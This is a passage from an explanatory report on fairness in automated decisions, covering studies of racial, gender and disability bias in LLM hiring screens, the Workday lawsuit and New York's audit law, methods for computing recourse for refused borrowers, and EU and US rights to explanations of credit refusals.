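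The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. Mistral's interview rate for White candidates barely changed, at about 33%, while its rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose for both groups, from 48.3% to 66.9% for White candidates and from 58.6% to 67.1% for Black candidates. Closing the gap explains only part of that rise, because both rates ended up well above the 58.6% that Black candidates had before the edit. The study did not measure whether the edited models still picked suitable candidates, so an employer would have to check this.

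Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the edit worked when the CV had no name. They removed the personal details and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After it, the model favoured candidates from the mostly White colleges by 2.1 points.

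The college result is the best evidence that the models were responding to race in particular. A college also suggests prestige and location, which could have contributed to the gap in interview rates. But neutralising the direction removed most of the gap, and the researchers had found that direction using artificial texts that signalled race, not these colleges.

### What access to the activations added

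Outcome testing was enough to discover the bias, measure it, and show that the instructions and the written reasoning were unreliable. Anyone who can send CVs to a model can run this kind of test. With access to the model's activations, the researchers also found a remedy and better evidence of the cause.

The researchers also explored whether they could predict the problem from a model's internals. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, to look for features related to race and gender that influenced decisions in the simple test. Models with more of these features seemed to become more biased in the realistic test. But the researchers had few models to compare, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. They still needed realistic outcome tests to find the bias and to confirm that the edit had worked.

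An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot make this edit, although the model's developer could. Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edit with retraining a model to make fairer decisions, so it is unclear which would work better.

### How the bias varies between models and tasks

Later studies mostly found the same direction of bias in interview decisions, but differed on its size. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, with 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. The 13 later models either had no significant race gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. Most of them also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

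The change after 2023 may come from alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms after it has learned to predict text. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after this training and found that it increased the advantage of female and Black candidates roughly fivefold. Part of the increase reflects a more general change in the models, because qualifications also had little effect before alignment training, and their effect more than tripled afterward.

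Wang and colleagues also found a bias against disabled candidates, which an edit for race and gender would not address. Across the 20 aligned models in their study, disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected than otherwise identical candidates. In the three models whose activations they examined, alignment training had shifted the representation of disability less favourably than those of race and gender. Human employers discriminated more in the earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses and Black applicants 32% fewer.

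The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Some of the difference came from the wording, because the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". With identical wording, three of four models still gave men higher estimates when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert.

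A model could therefore select men and women for interview equally often and still recommend lower pay for women. Equal interview rates can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. In Gao and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black candidates by 3.0 points overall, but it treated the two candidates differently in 15% of pairs. It chose the White candidate in about 1,460 of those pairs and the Black candidate in about 2,180. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, so the name could affect decisions even if the average gap were zero.

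### Clues that remain without a name

Employers often remove names from applications, but other details can reveal a candidate's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore. They then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities associated with particular groups, while keeping the job-related content the same.

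The 18 models tested tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, which again suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the setting. The models could identify ethnicity from an applicant's languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably make it fairer and sometimes increased the bias.

Karvonen and Marks's edit might reduce such effects, since it did so for colleges. But they tested it only for Black and White candidates and for men and women, with American employers. An edit along one direction could miss information about race that the model represents in other ways.

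### Mobley v. Workday and New York City's audit law

The best-known US lawsuit over automated hiring also focuses on outcomes. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he was Black, over 40 and disabled. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

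On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age, and the other proposed groups could include millions, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Workday argues that employers configure its tools differently and that it made none of the hiring decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. A hearing on whether to break up that group is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

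Biased software can affect hiring even when an employer makes the final decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that favored candidates of a particular race. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, which they can do without seeing inside it. Mills reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement. The city agency responsible has since gained a new commissioner and more staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive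 enforcement of the city's rules in general.

Unlike the experiments with matched CVs, the required audits compare the results of different people. If a company's Black applicants had less experience on average than its other applicants, a model that favoured Black candidates might select both groups at the same rate and appear unbiased. Sending it the same CV under different names would reveal the preference. The law also doesn't require auditors to compare disabled and non-disabled applicants, so an audit could miss the penalty that Wang and colleagues found.

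## Working out what a refused borrower could change

An audit can show that a tool treats one group worse than another, but a refused applicant can't learn from it how to get a different answer next time. Researchers have developed ways to calculate what the applicant could change, which is known as recourse. The calculations work well, but it is less certain that the advice still holds when the applicant reapplies, and researchers have rarely tested it with the people who would use it.

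### The smallest change

The toy lender refused an applicant with an income of 40,000, two late payments and nine years of credit history. The applicant scored −1.3 and needed zero. They could reach zero by earning 26,000 more. Clearing both late payments would add 1.2 and bring the score to −0.1, so they would then need to earn only 2,000 more.

To say which of these changes is smallest, we need a way to compare income with late payments. Wachter and colleagues proposed looking for the altered application x′ that solves

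min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The first term penalises any gap between f(x′) and y′. Software minimises the sum, raises the penalty's multiplier λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Developers train many models with a similar search, except that it changes the model's weights instead of the application.

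For the distance, they suggested

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of input k, is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences, instead of their squares, tends to produce advice that changes only a few inputs.

Suppose that the MAD at the toy lender is one for late payments and four years for credit history. The table shows the distances for two possible MADs of income.

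| Change that brings the score to zero | Distance if the MAD of income is 10,000 | Distance if it is 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 26,000 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| One late payment fewer, income up 14,000 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| No late payments, income up 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 13 more years of credit history | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The best advice is to clear the late payments in the first case and to earn more in the second. The applicant and the lender's formula are the same in both cases, and only other people's incomes differ.

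Wachter and colleagues used data on law students to show how much the choice of distance measure matters. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and they asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, one answer raised a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, and another lowered one from 3.7 to −1.6. Adjusting for the spread of each input made the grades realistic, but the answers for Black students still included becoming White. Those answers are evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, but students could not act on them.

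### The cheapest change a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes that are open to the person:

min cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here, a is the change and A(x) is the set of changes that this person can make. For example, a level of education can rise but not fall, the number of credit cards must be a whole number, and nobody can change their age at will.

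For linear models like the toy lender, they solve this as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the answers must be whole numbers. It works in four steps:

1. For each input that the person can change, the developer lists the allowed changes, such as an income rise of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to a limit.
2. Each allowed change gets a cost and a switch, which is 1 if the change is part of the advice and 0 if it is not. At most one switch per input can be on.
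3. The chosen changes, multiplied by the model's weights, must add at least as many points as the applicant lacks.
4. A solver finds the cheapest combination that meets these conditions, or proves that none exists.

The solver took less than a tenth of a second per person in the experiments. The proof matters because an ordinary search that finds nothing may have missed the answer.

Another applicant to the toy lender has an income of 20,000, no late payments and seven years of credit history, and also scores −1.3. If this person's income can rise by at most 10%, that adds only 0.1 to the score, and there are no late payments to clear. The only way left to get approved is to wait 12 years. If the developer also ruled out waits of more than five years, the solver would prove that this applicant has no recourse.

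The result therefore depends on the limits the developer sets. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits, to avoid judging a case hopeless too easily in an audit. Unrealistic demands on the borrower then show up as very high difficulty scores.

"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" measures the cost of a change by how far a person would have to move relative to everyone else. In an audit, a cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one input by 25 percentiles, for example from the 40th percentile of income to the 65th. For advice to individuals, the paper uses a formula that gives the same percentile change a higher cost near the top of the distribution, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile has more than six times the cost of moving from the 50th to the 55th.

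The solver can also produce a list of alternatives, called a flipset. After finding the easiest change, it rules out changing the same combination of inputs and searches again. In one credit card example, a refused person could either raise their latest payment from $0 to $790, or raise it to $515 and have a zero balance in two of the last six months instead of one.

### How ordinary choices by developers affect recourse

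Ustun and colleagues used these tools to test how developers' decisions affect what refused people can do. In one experiment, they used data on 30,000 credit card holders, with 16 inputs, to predict who would miss an upcoming payment. They trained the same type of model nine times, with increasing pressure to use few inputs. This hardly affected accuracy but greatly affected recourse.

With little pressure, every refused person could change something to get approved. With more, some people could not, and the median effort score among those who could rose from 0.20 to 0.39. An audit traced the problem to an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggest replacing it with a record of whether the person defaulted recently. A developer who compared only accuracy might have chosen a model that permanently shut some people out,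 even though another model with nearly the same accuracy did not.

Young adults often lack the credit history to get a loan, so they rarely appear in lenders' data on past borrowers. To imitate this gap, another experiment compared a model trained on 112,500 people of all ages with one trained on the same people without the 14,380 who were under 35. Both models approved 10% of people. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. The difference was smaller for other age groups.

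### Predictions that no action can change

Researchers call a prediction fixed when the person it applies to has no recourse. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained linear models on two credit datasets. They found fixed predictions for 22.2% of people in the dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO and 7.4% in the other.

A developer can find people with no recourse by running the solver on everyone in the training data, but others may turn up only after the model is in use. Lawless and colleagues check whole groups at once, such as all men aged 21 to 25. Their method, ReVer, looks for the largest set of input ranges within which nobody has recourse. It proves this using a theorem called Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results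 always gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. ReVer searches for the ranges and the contradiction together, which took less than five seconds on average.

In the FICO data, the researchers divided people into 155 groups by characteristics that cannot change. Checks on individuals in the training data suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups. ReVer could confirm this for only 54.2%. In the other 37.4%, the individual checks had missed a possible applicant with a fixed prediction. These figures may overstate the practical problem, because ReVer checks any combination of values within the observed ranges, including some that few or no real people have.

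ReVer needs only the model and a description of the people it applies to, so outsiders can use it when the data are secret. Lawless and colleagues tested a published tool that Pennsylvania developed to guide sentencing. The tool adds up points for 37 characteristics and rates people with fewer than five points as low risk. Even when they allowed every part of a person's criminal history to change, the tool could never rate two groups, defined by age and gender, as low risk.

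*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) reports a similar problem with models that predict reoffending. Of the defendants predicted to reoffend, 17.3% would have received the same prediction even if they had cleared their criminal history. Most of these predictions could change when the researchers treated age at release and a record of drug abuse as things a person could alter. Ustun and colleagues had warned in 2018 that such a model would condemn some defendants for their age alone.

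A fixed prediction can be appropriate. Lawless and colleagues point out that a filter for harmful posts should keep blocking them even if users change superficial details. A lender may also have good reasons to use an input that people cannot change, since it can make predictions more accurate and harder to manipulate.

### Inputs that move together

The calculations so far treat inputs as independent, but changing one often changes another. If the toy lender counts only late payments from the past year, the first applicant can clear both late payments by paying on time for a year. By then they will also have another year of credit history, which adds 0.1 and brings the score to exactly zero, so they don't need to earn the extra 2,000 advised earlier.

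Side effects can also work against the applicant. If a lender gave points for years in the current job, someone who changed jobs to earn more would lose those points.

Karimi and colleagues addressed this with causal recourse. As *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises their argument, a counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Their method chooses an action and works out its consequences. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write it as

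min cost(x, a) such that P( f(Xᵖ) = approval | x, do(a) ) ≥ t

where Xᵖ is the application after the action has had its effects, do(a) means that the person deliberately makes the change, and t is how certain the approval must be.

To give this kind of advice, someone has to know how changing one input would affect the others. Advice tailored to one person requires equations for these effects, such as how much a degree would raise that person's income. A less demanding method needs only a diagram of which inputs affect which, but it relies on average effects for similar people. Karimi and colleagues also developed a probabilistic method for cases where the causal knowledge is imperfect. A lender that gets the causes wrong could still give worse advice than one that ignores them.

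### Advice that expires

Most actions take time, and a lender may change its rules in the meantime. Suppose the first applicant follows the original advice by clearing both late payments and raising their income to 42,000. With the extra year of credit history, their score is now 0.1. But the lender has raised its cut-off to 0.2, so it refuses them again.

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists the assumptions that this breaks. Existing methods assumed that the model stays the same, that the world works as it did before, and that nothing changes except through the applicant's own actions.

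One remedy is to build in a margin. The applicant would have got the loan if the lender had told them to aim for 0.3. But every 0.1 of margin requires another 2,000 of income, and a large enough change can still exceed it. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) proved in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that for any fixed margin, there is some trend in people's circumstances that eventually makes the advice fail.

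They propose forecasting how those circumstances will change and giving advice that should work at a chosen future date. To test this, they added artificial trends, such as earnings that vary with the job market, to datasets on loans, incomes and reoffending. They kept the decision model fixed. The table shows the share of advice that worked when it was issued and 50 time steps later. For methods tested with two safety margins, it gives both results.

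| Dataset | Method | At first | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Ignores causes and time | 91–92% | 13–17% |
| Loans | Forecasts changes | 82% | 72% |
| Incomes | Ignores causes and time | 99% | 88–93% |
| Incomes | Forecasts changes | 98% | 96% |
| Reoffending | Ignores causes and time | 100% | 43–51% |
| Reoffending | Forecasts changes | 100% | 78% |

The forecasting method did much better on the loan data, partly because it told people to change their income, which the trend affected, and the other methods didn't. But its results there varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. On the reoffending data, a causal method that ignored time did better in the end, at 87%, because the forecast had underestimated the trend. Real trends may be stronger or weaker than the artificial ones, so the size of these drops is weak evidence of how quickly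 a real bank's advice would stop working.

De Toni and colleagues point out that giving returning applicants fresh advice does not fully solve the problem. The new steps also take time, and the requirements for approval may change again before the applicant finishes them.

Working out what a borrower should change is harder when a lender can fund only a fixed number of loans, because everyone who follows its advice raises the standard for everyone else. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon and Radanović, 2025) models how the pool of applicants changes as people act on the advice. Its algorithm learns by trial and error to recommend changes that should still be enough to get a loan throughout a set period, so applicants know how long they have to reapply.

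### Raising the score without becoming a better borrower

Some changes improve an applicant's score without making them any more likely to repay. One of the flipsets that Ustun and colleagues published, for a 28-year-old, included having one more payment that was 60 to 89 days late. Another, for a man in a German dataset, included getting a telephone. The models had presumably learned accidental patterns in the data, and the solver used them because its constraints didn't rule them out.

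Researchers distinguish between gaming, which changes only the prediction, and improvement, which changes the outcome the model is meant to predict. König and colleagues use the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model associates being qualified with having a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Earning the degree teaches skills, so it is a cause of being qualified. GitHub activity is an effect of being qualified, and a rejected candidate can fake it with a tool that submits code automatically every day.

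This works if only a few people do it, but if many do, GitHub activity stops indicating skill and the company's next model learns to give it no weight. People who followed the advice are then rejected again. In the earlier examples, advice expired because of outside changes, but here the change comes from people following the advice.

König and colleagues' remedy is to require that the action probably makes the person qualified, instead of requiring that it probably gets them accepted:

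min cost(x, a) such that P( Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a) ) ≥ t

Here Lᵖ is 1 if the person is actually qualified after the action, which for a lender would mean being likely to repay. An accurate model should then approve most people who follow the advice.

The researchers compared this method with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse in five artificial settings and one based on real data about college grades. In each, applicants followed the advice, and the researchers retrained the model on data that included them. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for people who had followed either of the older methods dropped by nearly 80%. For people who had followed the improvement method, acceptance rates did not change in any setting. The test was demanding for the older methods because the researchers had deliberately made gaming the model easier than improving. When the easiest change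 is also a real improvement, the methods may give the same advice.

Even real improvement does not guarantee approval. In another of their examples, candidates without a degree are rejected only if they also lack independence, which GitHub activity reveals. The company advises the rejected candidates to get a degree. When they do, the share of degree holders who are less independent rises. If these new degree holders make up just 20% of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree and an active GitHub account. König and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under certain mathematical conditions. These conditions cover many common types of model, but a lender would find them hard to check.

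They advise organisations to recommend only changes that can make the applicant better qualified. This protects applicants from wasted effort and addresses lenders' fear that explanations help people game the system. But these changes can be harder to make. Someone who urgently needs a loan might prefer an easy change that works today, even if it would stop working once others copied it.

### Unequal costs for similar applicants

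The two applicants to the toy lender both score −1.3. One can reach zero by paying on time for a year, while the other may have to wait 12 years. An auditor who compared only their scores, or their groups' approval rates, would see no difference between them.

Ustun and colleagues looked for such differences between men and women in the German dataset, which covers 1,000 loan customers. They left gender out of the model and compared people with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risks. Recourse could still be harder for one gender, because the remaining inputs can differ between men and women.

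*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) presents a way to examine this before a model is deployed. The software summarises the available recourse as a short set of rules for each group. A rule might state that low-income people in one group need a slightly higher income, while similar people in another group also need to change jobs. The software balances how often the rules work, how many refused people they cover, how hard the changes are to make, and how easy the rules are to read. The summary can help an organisation decide whether to deploy the model, while a list of changes for one refused applicant comes too late for that.

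Developers can also try to reduce the differences during training. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* describes methods that train a model to make recourse similarly difficult for different groups, and others that train it to offer recourse to more people. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) adds that time can create inequality, and examines how recommendations that ignore time affect minorities.

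All these comparisons depend on how researchers measure the difficulty of a change. By default, Ustun and colleagues treat a shift of ten percentiles as equally difficult for every input. Rawal and Lakkaraju instead ask experts which of two inputs is harder to change, and calculate the difficulty of changing each input from many such answers. Comparing two inputs is easier than giving exact numbers, but experts may not know how hard a change is for a particular person.

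### Circumstances that the lender does not know about

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued that counterfactual explanations depend on hidden assumptions about people's lives. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) illustrates this with a loan applicant whom the lender advises to earn $10,000 more. The applicant has to look after children and cannot work extra shifts. They could easily use less of their credit limit by paying for more things with a debit card, but the explanation does not mention this option.

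The alternative is to give the applicant reason codes, a ranked list of the inputs that counted most against them. Credit scorers already use such lists. The list does not show how much to change each input, but it lets the applicant choose which ones to change.

Upadhyay and colleagues compared the two in an online experiment, analysing the answers of 100 people. Participants played career counsellors advising students whom a simple model had rejected for a paid internship. Each student had four skills, rated from zero to five stars, and could improve them by taking courses. Participants had to choose courses that would get the student accepted as soon as possible, and earned a small bonus for doing so.

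The model and the explanations did not account for when each course was available. In half of the tasks, the timetable allowed the student to follow the counterfactual explanation and reapply after two semesters. In the others, following the explanation took three semesters, although a different combination of courses took only two.

The researchers had expected counterfactuals to get more students accepted than reason codes, but the two did about equally well. When the timetable conflicted with the explanation, students whose counsellors had seen reason codes got in sooner. Participants' comments suggest that this was because most of those who saw counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those who saw reason codes more often considered speed as well.

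Two further experiments tested ways to improve on reason codes. Showing how much each skill mattered made no significant difference. Offering two counterfactuals instead of one raised the acceptance rate above that for reason codes, but students still got in later when the timetable was unfavourable. This supports giving people several options, as Wachter and colleagues and Ustun and colleagues had suggested, though two were not always enough.

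In all three experiments, participants liked reason codes least, so asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which helps them. The tasks were much simpler than borrowing. The model had only four inputs, the courses always had the promised effect, and participants advised imaginary students instead of changing their own lives.

### How much evidence there is from real borrowers

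None of these studies reports a refused borrower who followed such advice and then got a loan. The credit experiments used records of past customers to calculate what a model would have done if the records had been different, without giving anyone advice.

Researchers have put far more work into generating advice than into testing it. Upadhyay and colleagues mention surveys covering more than 350 algorithms for producing counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites a review of 127 papers on such explanations, of which only 36 tested them with users and 7% compared different methods. It adds that many of the user tests had serious flaws, such as too few participants. Ma and Rundensteiner (2024) found that little research had assessed which methods best help people change a decision.

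Newer studies involve users, but often with invented applications. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), for example, created loan applications with only five inputs so that ordinary people could easily compare suggestions. It also estimated how much weight each participant gave to different changes. Such a study can show which advice people find reasonable, but not whether they could follow it or whether a bank would then approve them.

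Most of the deployments that Bhatt and colleagues found in 2020 served engineers rather than the people affected, so there may have been few real cases to study. Banks have some of the necessary data in their records of people who were refused and later reapplied. De Toni and colleagues say these records are usually proprietary, and suggest extending to other industries a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act that gives approved researchers access to data from large online platforms.

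## What a refused applicant is entitled to be told

A lender that knows what a refused applicant could change to get approved may not have to tell them. EU and US law both entitle people to an explanation of certain refusals, but an explanation of one decision may not help them with their next application.

An applicant may want to know the reason for the refusal, whether the lender made a mistake, and how to succeed next time. If the toy lender counted two late payments but gives only "late payments" as its reason, the applicant cannot check whether the count is right or tell whether clearing them would be enough.

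### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court documents as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it did not have to give her more information than it already had.

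In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet. The company had told CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had arrived at the score. The information also appeared to be wrong, because it suggested that CK had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

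The company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK appealed to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

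The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK won her case in the federal court.

### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU decided that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how, even if the method is complex. The judges reasoned that people can hardly use their other GDPR rights, which are to ask for a human to review an automated decision, give their point of view and contest the result, without knowing the reasons for the decision.

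Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand either. The expert's aim was to let a specialist use the formula and the values to recalculate CK's score and check the company's account, whereas the CJEU wanted CK herself to understand that account.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it is unfaithful if the company used a different calculation for the phone operator. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

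The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The toy lender could tell its first applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 66,000 instead of 40,000.

That sentence is accurate, but it would leave the applicant unaware that the lender also counted late payments. A company that gave only the smallest change could therefore fail to meet the CJEU's requirement to explain which data it had used. Listing the inputs as well would be safer. The CJEU offered the counterfactual as one acceptable form of explanation for this kind of profiling but did not require it.

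### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list.

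The applicant may therefore receive only part of the information, but the company cannot decide by itself what to withhold. A court that has the formula and other people's scores can also check whether the explanation is faithful, which applicants cannot do alone.

The CJEU did not decide how much CK should see. It interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes.

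### Which decisions the EU rules cover

The right CK used applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A credit agency could argue that it only supplies a score and that its customer makes the decision.

In an earlier case, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and did not make the decisions. The CJEU rejected this argument in December 2023 and announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that scoring is permitted only under certain conditions. According to the National Law Review, calculating a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this ruling, CK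 might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the phone operator had not calculated the score and Dun & Bradstreet could have claimed that it had not made the decision.

The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for the SCHUFA ruling. The Vienna court did not withdraw its questions afterwards, because the ruling established when a score counts as a decision but not what the agency has to explain. It is still open to argument how strongly a company must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. A loan officer who treats the score as one piece of evidence among many may put the decision outside the rule.

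Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems.

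### Refusal notices in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the Senate report on the 1976 law that introduced this duty. The senators expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. They also expected applicants to learn what was wrong with their credit, such as "their short residence in the area" or a recent change of job.

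The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, explains them in *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant about their right to ask for them. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

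The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it seems odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

However, lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The CFPB lets them write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". That is less than the senators described in 1976. An applicant can probably guess that a longer residence is better, but it is harder to guess whether a lender considers a car too old or too new.

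US law covers some cases that the GDPR right does not, because lenders must give reasons even when a person makes the decision. If a lender uses both a score and a loan officer's judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the application failed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer rejects them, the lender must give the officer's reasons. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both stages.

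Newer models can make the reasons for a refusal harder to state. Some lenders analyse the money going in and out of an applicant's bank account, and the standard reasons on the CFPB's sample forms may not describe what they found. Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that lenders can add their own reasons to the forms. It also points out that machine learning may be easier to use because lenders don't have to explain how a factor affected the decision, so they can name an input even if they can't make its role clear to the applicant.

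### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to credit decisions based on complex models, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). In the second, the agency told lenders not to rely on the reasons listed on its sample forms if these did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused someone.

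The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. This removed the agency's advice about complex models, but lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons because the law and the regulation require it. A lender that ticks the closest reason on a form instead of giving the actual one still risks breaking the rules.

The 2026 changes went further, but they concerned discrimination. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB summarises a rule it issued on 22 April. The rule removed the "effects test", under which lenders could be liable for disparate impact. The agency now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. The summary lists no changes to refusal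 notices.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, another agency that enforces consumer law, also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

On 29 October, two organisations asked a federal court in Massachusetts to block the CFPB's changes. Their lawsuit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) presents their case on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, one of the groups representing them.

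Refusal notices cannot replace the effects test, because each notice covers only one person. Suppose a lender uses an input that barely helps to predict repayment but excludes many Black applicants. Each of them might receive an accurate notice naming the input, but none of them could see the pattern. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) looks for such patterns in records of about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. Those records are confidential, so the platform's applicants could not have done this analysis themselves.

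### Choosing the reasons

The reasons on a notice depend on how the lender selects them. The CFPB accepts various methods and describes two. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each input with those of a group and selects the inputs where the applicant fell furthest below. The group is all applicants in one method, and those who scored at or slightly above the minimum in the other.

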